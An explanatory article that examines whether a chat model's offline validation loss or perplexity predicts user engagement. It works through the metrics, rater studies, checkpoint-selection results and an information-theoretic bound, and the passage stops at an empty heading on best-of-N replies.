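# Is offline validation loss a valid proxy for user engagement in deployed chat models?

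## What are validation loss and engagement, and when is one a proxy for the other?

Companies that run chat products build more versions of their models than they can test on users. A team might end a training run with twenty checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) but be able to test only three. The usual method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares what they do. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes this bottleneck at Meta, where measuring engagement once takes seven days and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons that teams would like to make.

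Validation loss is a model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. The team can compute it for all twenty checkpoints in minutes, before release. Engagement means how much people use the product, so the team can measure it only after release. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of an outcome that is slower, costlier or harder to measure. Validation loss would be a good proxy for engagement if users talked longer with the checkpoints that had lower loss and came back to them more often. The team could then fill its three slots with the three lowest-loss checkpoints. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares the validation loss of many chat models with their effects on engagement in randomized tests. The existing evidence mostly concerns individual links between the two.

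### Validation loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To compute validation loss, the developer takes a held-out text of $T$ tokens, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

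Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural and the bit if they are base 2. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains that each term of the sum, measured in bits, is the smallest number of bits that can store that token for a reader who has the same model, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. "Cross-entropy loss" and "log-perplexity" are other names for the same average.

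Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss in nats. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the four words these (invented) probabilities:

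| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The logs add up to 11.513. Dividing by four gives a loss of 2.878 nats per token and a perplexity of about 17.8. The one surprising word, "chocolate", accounts for 40% of the total.

Now suppose a second model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate". The model gives "choc" a probability of 0.0125 and "olate" a probability of 0.8 after "choc". The product is 0.01, so both models give the sentence the same probability. But the same 11.513 nats are now spread over five tokens, so the loss drops to 2.303 and the perplexity to 10, although the second model predicts the sentence no better than the first.

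Bits per byte removes this artefact by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, $B$, which no tokenizer can change:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T \cdot L}{B \ln 2}$$

The sentence is 23 bytes long, so both models score 0.72.

Dividing loss by bytes does not make results on different texts comparable, because some text is easier to predict. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers. OpenAI tested all 13 models in the series on one fixed held-out set from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5 (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). These scores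 are weak evidence of how well either model would predict a flirtatious chat or a request for a recipe. Anthropic then published its own curve, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, since each company uses its own data and units. Even within OpenAI's series, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

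The team with twenty checkpoints from one run is in a better position because its checkpoints share a tokenizer and it can score them all on the same text. It still has to choose that text, and the checkpoints might rank differently on novels than on logged chats.

### From pretraining to product

Several stages separate the model that a loss figure usually describes from the one that users talk to.

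In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Training reduces the loss given by the formula above, computed on that text, and produces a base model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves both describe models at this stage.

Developers then fine-tune the base model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with fictional characters, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that this step kept the next-word objective, so validation loss still measures the training objective. The company chose novels because training on standard conversational data had made the chatbot bland. A model fine-tuned on dialogue would presumably have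 had lower loss on dialogue, despite being blander.

After that the objective usually changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which began as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Meta first fine-tuned the model on example responses, many of them picked out by a reward model (a model that scores responses by predicted human preference or user reaction). It then briefly used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes its own responses and learns to produce those that the reward model scores highly. This stage does not train the model to get better at predicting held-out human text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities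 for pacing the frontier*, likewise says of Anthropic's figures that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later.

Decoding turns the trained model's probabilities into a reply. Chai used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot generated several responses, four by default, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. This can change which reply the user sees, but it doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so its validation loss stays the same.

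Engagement also depends on the product around the model, which validation loss cannot measure. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Chai also capped non-paying users at 70 messages a day, which left a visible spike at 70 in its chart of conversation lengths.

A developer can compute validation loss after any training stage, as long as the model still outputs token probabilities. After reinforcement learning, though, the loss measures how well a model trained to write pleasing replies still predicts other people's text. Two models with equal pretraining loss can also differ greatly by the time they are deployed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with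 much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed base-model perplexity still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier. Both findings concern capability, not engagement.

### The loss of a classifier

Papers on engagement often mention a "validation loss" that is something else. Developers train classifiers to predict what a user will do after a given response, and these models have a held-out error of their own. For a single response it is

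$$\ell = -\left[\,y\ln s + (1-y)\ln(1-s)\,\right]$$

where $s$ is the predicted probability of the action and $y$ is 1 if the user took it and 0 if not. At Meta, Li and colleagues predicted whether a user would start a new session within six hours, and Nie and colleagues whether the user would carry on the conversation within ten minutes. If such a classifier gives a return a probability of 0.7 and the user does come back, the loss is 0.36 nats; if the user stays away, it is 1.20.

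Classifier loss is also computed with cross-entropy, so it is easy to confuse with a chat model's validation loss, but it measures how well a second model predicts people's behavior rather than how well the chat model predicts text. Irvine and colleagues report keeping the reward model weights from the training pass with the lowest validation loss. Because that loss belongs to the reward model, their choice is not evidence that a chatbot with lower loss on text is more engaging.

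The classifier's score is a third number. Once the classifier is trained, a team can run it on responses from a new chat model and use the average score as a rating of that model. As Li and colleagues warn, a classifier with very low loss on old logs can still rate new models inaccurately, because they may behave in ways that don't appear in the logs.

### Measures of engagement

Chai's quickest measure is mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of sessions and $|C|$ is the number of exchanges in session $C$,

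$$\text{MCL} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|$$

Average conversation length is an unstable measure because a few very long conversations can shift it. Of the 531,044 conversations on Chai on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues found that the tail follows a power law with a slope of about −1.8. A distribution that falls off so slowly has no finite mean, so the sample average doesn't settle as more conversations are added. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the average usable, but a change that lengthened 90-message conversations to 150 would remove them from the count and could lower the average.

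Retention is slower. Day-$X$ retention is the share of users who are active on the $X$th day after their first conversation. Also at Chai, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, write it for a group $G$ of new users, of whom $S(k)$ chat on day $k$:

$$R(k) = \frac{S(k)}{|G|}$$

If 1,200 of 10,000 new users chat on day 30, day-30 retention is 12%. Holidays and the app's growth affect retention in every group, so Lu and colleagues divide each group's retention by the control group's. If the control group's retention were 10%, the ratio would be 1.2. They then plot the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of the day and fit a straight line. The intercept gives the new model's early advantage, and the slope shows whether that advantage grows or fades. This takes a month, and each group has to keep the same chatbot throughout.

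Meta's two measures fit into a week. For engagement breadth, let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ was active in period $d$ (a day, say) and 0 if not. With $n$ users and $D$ periods,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}$$

so someone active on three days out of seven contributes 3/7. Engagement depth takes each user's total activity over the week, $S_i$, and averages it over only those users who did anything at all:

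$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\#\{i : S_i > 0\}}$$

Nie and colleagues report both as a percentage lift, $100 \times (\text{test}/\text{control} - 1)$.

Depth, the number of messages per active user, can fall just because more people try the product. Suppose the control group has 40 active users who send ten messages each, and the test group has 40 users just like them plus ten newcomers who send two each. Depth is 10 in the control group and 8.4 in the test group, even though the test group sends more messages in total (420 versus 400). Since measures of engagement can move in different directions, a claim that loss predicts "engagement" has to name the measure.

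### What a proxy can predict

Once a team has chosen its validation text and its measure of engagement, lower loss could predict engagement in a weak or a demanding sense.

At a minimum, a valid proxy would show which of two models, a candidate or the current one, gets higher engagement: the one with the lower validation loss. This is enough for deciding whether to replace the current model. However, many real A/B tests end with a confidence interval that includes zero, so they don't identify a winner. Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the test shows a clear effect in the predicted direction. They also make no prediction when the confidence interval for their offline score includes zero.

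The team with twenty checkpoints needs a ranking that is accurate, especially at the top, and getting most pairs right does not guarantee that. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs. A score that put the most engaging checkpoint last and the other nineteen in perfect order would get 171 pairs right, or 90%, but the team would never test its best model. Li and colleagues therefore look at the ends of the list. They take the arms (the versions in an experiment) that their score places in the top fifth, up to a maximum of three, and count how many belong there according to users.

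Predicting the size of the effect is even harder. A team deciding whether a model is worth twice the running cost needs to know whether a 0.05-nat drop in loss will increase active days by 1% or 10%. Loss is measured in nats and engagement in days or messages, so someone has to estimate a conversion from past experiments. There is no reason to expect that conversion to hold for another product. Changing a score's units doesn't affect which model wins or how models rank, but it changes every predicted effect size. Although Li and colleagues fitted such a conversion for their own score, they do not claim that the sizes it predicts are correct for a seven-day test.

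A proxy could do well at all of this and still fail once a team starts optimizing for it. For Meta's twelfth model, the reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Validation loss is also easy to lower without making a chatbot more engaging, for example by adding training text that resembles the validation set. Choosing the best of twenty finished checkpoints optimizes a proxy much less than training against it for thousands of steps. But validation loss is already partly optimized before that choice, because pretraining minimizes the same quantity on similar text.

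## Do people prefer talking to models with lower loss?

If lower loss makes people use a chatbot more, it is presumably because the replies are better. Researchers can test whether lower loss improves replies without a live product by paying people to rate conversations. The results depend on how similar the models are. When Google compared versions of one chatbot with the same training data and decoding method, raters strongly favored those with lower loss. But among models that differed in fine-tuning or decoding, raters sometimes preferred the one with higher loss, or clearly preferred one of two chatbots with the same loss.

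### Eight versions of Meena

The best evidence for the proxy comes from Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is also specific.

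The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific replies. Asking about specificity stops bland chatbots from scoring well. Google built a toy bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT. But none of the toy bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

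Google collected the ratings in two ways. In a static test, each model replied to the same 1,477 snippets of conversation, and five workers labeled each reply. In an interactive test, workers chatted with the model about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labeled its replies as they went, for about 100 conversations per model. Individual labels were noisy, with workers agreeing on 76% of labels for sensibleness and 66% for specificity, but the averages were much steadier. When Google repeated each test seven times on its best model, the SSA had a standard deviation of only one or two percentage points.

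*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) compares eight versions of Google's chatbot Meena. They differed in the number of layers and attention heads, the length of training, the transformer variant, and whether they learned from the real next token or another model's predictions. Perplexity explained 93% of the variance in Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) in the interactive test and 94% in the static test. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an interactive SSA of 72%, while people chatting with each other scored 86%.

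With only eight points, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.99 for the interactive $R^2$. Even the low end would be a strong relationship, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The bigger limitation is that the eight versions were so similar. They were all trained on the same conversations, without reinforcement learning, and each sampled 20 candidate replies and showed the most probable one. The test text was also social media conversation, so perplexity measured how well each version had learned to imitate people chatting online, which is close to what raters were judging. The result supports using loss to choose between versions of one chatbot, as the team with twenty checkpoints wants to do. However, if those checkpoints come from late in a single run, their losses will probably be close together, and a strong trend across a wide range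 of models doesn't guarantee that loss will rank such similar ones correctly.

### Changing the replies without changing the loss

Google also improved Meena's SSA from 72% to 79% without retraining it. Restricting sampling to the 40 most likely tokens and raising the temperature from 0.88 to 1 added two points. Most of the rest came from a rule that discarded candidate replies that repeated an earlier turn. Such repetition had affected about a third of conversations. Sampling 20 candidates scored about ten points higher than sampling one.

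A poor decoding method could also spoil the best model's replies. Google asked the version with a perplexity of 10.2 "Why do you like the ocean?" and used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole reply. Most of the top ten results were variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it." With random sampling, the same kind of model gave replies about snorkeling, moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology.

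*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much decoding matters to raters. Raters saw two conversations side by side and chose which speaker they would rather talk to for a long conversation. In one experiment, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot produced both conversations by talking to itself. The only difference was that in one of them the decoder could not end a reply before it reached 20 tokens. Raters preferred the version with the 20-token minimum by 83% to 17%. A minimum of five tokens made no clear difference (52% to 48%), and a minimum of 40 did about as well as 20.

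The effect also appeared when people chatted with the model. Roller and colleagues compared BlenderBot's conversations with Meena conversations published by Google. Raters split 50–50 between the two chatbots when BlenderBot used standard beam search, but preferred BlenderBot by 75% to 25% when it used the 20-token minimum. The minimum increased BlenderBot's average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, and the people talking to it also wrote more, averaging 16.3 tokens per message instead of 11.3. BlenderBot's perplexity was the same in both comparisons, so perplexity alone gave no reason to expect a difference.

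Decoding can also change how two models compare. Roller and colleagues built a variant that looked up a human-written reply and used it as a suggestion when writing its own. The variant had slightly higher perplexity than the plain model (an average of 14.16 against 13.76 for the small versions). Without a minimum reply length, raters still preferred the variant. With the 20-token minimum on both models, its lead shrank to 56–44 and was no longer statistically significant. A team that compares checkpoints by loss therefore has to fix its decoding settings first, and the settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit another.

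### Comparing chatbots built in different ways

ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition, let researchers compare automatic scores with human opinions across teams. The organizers first ranked 23 entries by three automatic metrics (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*). These were perplexity, Hits@1 (the percentage of times a model picked the real next reply out of 20 candidates) and F1 (a measure of how many words a model's reply shared with the real one). Six of the top seven teams then advanced to human evaluation. Paid raters chatted with each chatbot for four to six turns and scored how much they enjoyed the chat from 1 to 4.

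| Entry | Perplexity | Hits@1 (%) | F1 | Enjoyment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | none | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | none | 64.8 | none | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | none | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | none | 18.39 | 1.60 |

Hugging Face won on every automatic metric, but raters preferred Lost in Conversation. Lost in Conversation has no perplexity score on the leaderboard, so we can't tell whether raters chose the model with higher or lower perplexity. Among the four rated entries with perplexity scores, Hugging Face had both the lowest perplexity and the highest rating, and the entry with lower perplexity was rated higher in five of the six pairs. The exception was Happy Minions and Mohd Shadab Alam, whose perplexities differed by less than one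 point. F1 was a much worse metric, and the organizers found that a bot that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entry on it.

To find out why Hugging Face had lost, Dinan and colleagues had two annotators re-rate a sample of the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. Both agreed with the paid raters, and a common complaint was that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. Over 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "how" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. Dinan and colleagues only tentatively attribute the lower rating to the questions. But perplexity could not have revealed this habit, because it measures how well the chatbot predicts replies in conversations between people, not what it says in its own conversations.

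BlenderBot is a cleaner case of raters preferring the model with higher perplexity. The largest version, with 9.4 billion parameters, had an average perplexity of 8.59 on four sets of conversations, compared with 8.98 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But the larger model beat Meena in 67% of comparisons, and the smaller one beat it in 75%. When Roller and colleagues compared the two versions directly, raters preferred the smaller one 56% of the time.

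This difference in perplexity is only about 0.04 nats of loss. Ratings did improve alongside a difference about ten times as large. Fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter model on those four sets of conversations cut its average perplexity on them from 13.71 to 8.98, or about 0.42 nats, and its win rate against Meena rose from 53% to 75%. But the lower loss may not be why the win rate rose. Researchers had designed the conversations to show personality, empathy and knowledge, and raters may have liked the model for having learned to show these qualities.

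Dinan and colleagues also argue that an untrained model will do badly on all automatic metrics, and that training it to improve on any of them will make people like it more. It remains unclear whether these metrics can distinguish between models of similar quality, which a team choosing a release candidate needs to do.

### Training past the lowest loss

During fine-tuning, a model's answers can improve while its validation loss rises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Validation loss started to rise after one pass through the data (an epoch), which is normally a sign that a model is memorizing its training examples. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs anyway, because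 both the reward model's scores and people's preferences kept improving, and it chose the final fine-tuned model by reward-model score. If it had used validation loss, it would have kept a model from around the end of the first epoch, which people liked less.

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) reports the same pattern at Meta. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. As training went on, the model's perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, but the quality of its replies, which ChatGPT graded for helpfulness from 1 to 6, rose too. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters behaved similarly. The team ended up choosing checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 test prompts. This evidence is a little weaker than InstructGPT's, because a language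 model did the grading for this comparison and Stack Exchange answers are only one kind of text an assistant has to write.

Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can produce a model whose replies are rated worse. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) compared 15 checkpoints saved while fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model, to follow instructions. It selected the one whose replies won most often against GPT-4 Turbo's on 100 held-out prompts, after adjusting for length. That checkpoint, from epoch 11, won 29.77% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges which reply is better. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss won 16.5%.

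Loss is also a poor guide to preference when only one of the models was trained on human feedback. OpenAI's labelers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model would almost certainly have predicted ordinary web text better, but it had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Pretraining loss and test scores

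Since 2025, most research on this question has used tests with right answers instead of human opinions. These studies test whether lower loss makes a model more capable, which may matter to users but is not the same as being good to talk to.

For pretraining, the case for loss is fairly good. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Their average accuracy on five language tests falls on a single curve when plotted against validation loss in bits per byte. The same is true of harder tests in math and programming, but that result is weaker evidence because small models score close to zero on those tests, so the paper instead measures how well each model predicts the correct answer, which is another kind of loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan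 and colleagues in which models with the same pretraining loss had similar capabilities even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differed, provided that the pretraining data stayed the same, as it did for Meena's eight versions.

Other work finds the link less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published attempts to predict large models' task performance from the pretraining loss of smaller ones. The results closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. This is a serious problem for predicting the size of an improvement, but less of one for judging which of two models is better, because scores can still improve as loss falls, even if they improve unevenly.

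Again, when models differ only slightly in loss, the one with lower loss is not always better. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), seven models with lower validation loss than the baseline were all more accurate on average, but ranking the seven by loss and by accuracy gave slightly different orders. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss sometimes ended up worse. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions a more extreme example from machine translation, where loss can keep falling while the translations get worse.

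A model can also improve while its validation loss gets worse. When developers run short of text and repeat it many times, validation loss eventually rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that ordinary language models kept improving on benchmarks after this point, because the gap between the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers was still growing.

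### Loss after fine-tuning

Chat products use fine-tuned models, for which newer results are less favorable to validation loss. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) covers 75 fine-tuning runs on math and commonsense questions, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss reduced accuracy by 0.76 percentage points compared with keeping the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 1.32). This is a meaningful drop, since the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run were 3.5 points apart.

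The size of the validation sets does not seem to be the problem. In 60 of the math runs, increasing them from 32 examples to more than 300 improved selection by loss by only 0.05 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. Checking the answers that each checkpoint generated worked better than loss, by 0.71 points with the larger sets, but Chang and colleagues could not show that it beat keeping the last checkpoint.

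*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studied models that carry out multi-step tasks. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest at the end of the first epoch, but the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later. *EvoLM* (2025) compared many fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models, rather than checkpoints from one run, and found almost no correlation between validation perplexity and accuracy on reasoning problems. Scores from a reward model predicted accuracy much better.

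The main exception comes from Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on four customers' tasks and compared validation loss with an automated judge's scores. With the model, dataset and training recipe fixed, lower loss went with better scores. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always came with a better score. The relationship did not carry over from one model family to the other. Training beyond about two epochs, when loss began to rise, brought no benefit, whereas the InstructGPT and LIMA papers reported gains from training after loss rose.

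Baseten's training data may explain the difference. A model had revised each example until the example passed the customer's own evaluation, and the judge used the same criteria. Validation loss therefore measured how well a model could predict text already known to score well. A chat company could try something similar with a large collection of replies known to keep users coming back, but logged conversations and novels don't meet that standard.

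Rising loss can still matter if a model will be trained further. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), repeating the fine-tuning data raised models' scores at first but reduced their later gains from reinforcement learning. Validation loss after fine-tuning was strongly correlated with those gains. Many chat models go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, as Meta's character chatbots did, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring fine-tuned checkpoint may end up with a worse final product.

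### Raters and users

All of the human evidence above comes from people whom researchers paid or recruited, and their opinions can differ from what users do. The most obvious difference is that users can leave when they get bored. Google required its raters to talk to Meena for at least 14 turns, so even a boring chatbot would have produced conversations that long.

Short tests can also miss problems that would annoy someone who came back every day. In 100 conversations, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot used "Do you have" 110 times, whereas people used it six times in the same number of messages. Roller and colleagues trained a version that repeated stock phrases less often, but raters did not find it more engaging. They suspected that 14-turn chats, judged one at a time, were too short for raters to notice the repetition, and expected their chatbots to become repetitive and dull over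 days or weeks. Lost in Conversation might have had the same problem, since only 86% of its replies in the ConvAI2 tests were unique, compared with 97% of Hugging Face's.

The result also depends on what researchers ask. Roller and colleagues had raters compare two versions of BlenderBot with Meena. When they asked who raters would prefer to talk to for a long time, the standard version won 75% of the vote against Meena and a less repetitive version won 64%. When they asked which speaker sounded more human, the less repetitive version did better, with 70% to the standard version's 65%. Neither question measures whether raters would return the next day, and people may not be able to predict that about themselves.

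The labelers who rated InstructGPT's answers hadn't written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler may misunderstand what the person who wrote a prompt wanted. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but two labelers who agreed could both be wrong about which answer would have satisfied the user.

The ConvAI2 organizers also tried a test closer to real use, inviting volunteers to chat with the competing chatbots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of the conversations were nonsensical or offensive, and one volunteer typed little except "Bye" before rating the chatbot 5 out of 5. The organizers discarded the results because they could not reliably filter out such conversations.

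A quality score may not measure how well a product serves its purpose. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed to keep people engaged over the long term, had an SSA of 31%, lower than the 35% of Google's toy bot that only said "I don't know" and "ok", although the toy bot was scored on the static test and XiaoIce on the interactive one. The comparison was also unfair to XiaoIce because most of the volunteers shared one account, which interfered with the profile that XiaoIce builds of each user, and because the public version was limited. Volunteers said that its replies were often generic or made little sense, but also that they showed empathy and personality, which SSA does not measure.

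## Why can loss and engagement move apart?

Validation loss averages a model's prediction error over replies that someone else wrote, while engagement depends on the replies the model writes. A model can therefore get better at predicting those replies while its own become duller. Basic probability theory shows how far loss and engagement can diverge, and practical problems such as slow replies can widen the gap.

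### Loss as entropy plus divergence

Suppose a developer has a set of held-out conversations. Let $c$ stand for a conversation so far, $p(r \mid c)$ for how often the held-out text continues it with the reply $r$, and $q(r \mid c)$ for the probability that the model writes $r$. The expected loss per reply is

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\left[-\ln q(r \mid c)\right]$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln p(r \mid c)$ inside the average splits it into two parts:

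$$L(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\left[-\ln p(r \mid c)\right]}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(r \mid c)}{q(r \mid c)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, or how unpredictable the replies would be even to someone who knew $p$ exactly. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from the model's probabilities differing from the data's. It is zero if the model matches the data exactly and positive otherwise. Dividing everything by the number of tokens in a reply gives the usual loss per token.

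The entropy of a text is the same for every model, so any difference between two models' losses on that text comes from the divergence. But the developer measures only the sum of entropy and divergence, so they can't tell how much of a loss of 2.5 nats a better model could remove. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's chief scientist counts this "unknown floor" among the difficulties of using perplexity to compare models.

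Engagement is a different average. Let $e(c, r)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how well a reply works, such as the probability that the user answers it. The model's engagement is then

$$E(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\left[e(c, r)\right]$$

The replies in this formula come from the model, $q$, while those in the loss come from the data, $p$. The loss also includes no term for what users like.

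For example, suppose that half of the held-out replies are questions, which users always answer, and the other half are remarks, which users always ignore. A model that reproduces this mix has the lowest possible loss and gets an answer 50% of the time. A model that asks questions 60% of the time gets an answer 60% of the time, but its loss is 0.020 nats per reply higher. A model that asks questions 40% of the time has that same higher loss and gets an answer 40% of the time. Ranking the three by loss would put the model with the middle answer rate first and tie the models with the highest and lowest rates.

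### How much does low loss guarantee?

If a model's divergence from the data is small enough, its engagement has to be close to the data's. The total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of replies. Because $e$ runs from 0 to 1, the average of $e$ cannot differ between model and data by more than this distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the distance to the square root of half the divergence. Together they give

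$$\left|E(q) - E(p)\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The table shows the largest possible difference in engagement for several sizes of divergence, assuming replies of 50 tokens.

| Divergence per reply (nats) | Divergence per token (nats) | Largest possible difference in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.000004 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
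| 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

At a divergence of 1 nat per reply, the bound is 0.71 of the whole range. If users answer half of the replies in the data, the bound allows them to answer anywhere from none to all of the model's replies. A sharper inequality would not narrow this range much, because in the example with questions and remarks, a model with a divergence of 1 nat could ask questions either 96.5% or 3.5% of the time.

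Differences of this size are common. The two largest versions of BlenderBot differed in loss by about 0.04 nats per token, or about 0.9 nats over a 20-token reply. The version with the higher loss must have diverged from the data by at least that much. For loss alone to guarantee engagement to within one percentage point, a model would have to match the data to within 0.000004 nats per token, and no real chatbot is likely to come close.

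Even a model that matched the held-out text perfectly would be only as engaging as that text. If the text consists of boring conversations, a model with the lowest possible loss will be boring too. To be more engaging than the text by some amount $\delta$, a model must differ from it by at least $2\delta^2$ nats per reply, so its loss must be higher than a perfect imitator's.

This also suggests that loss should work well while a chatbot is less engaging than its held-out text. All eight versions of Meena were worse at conversation than the people they imitated, so a version that came closer to human conversation had a good chance of being better. Once a chatbot is about as engaging as its held-out text, getting closer to that text no longer has a good chance of making it more engaging.

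### Choosing the best of several replies

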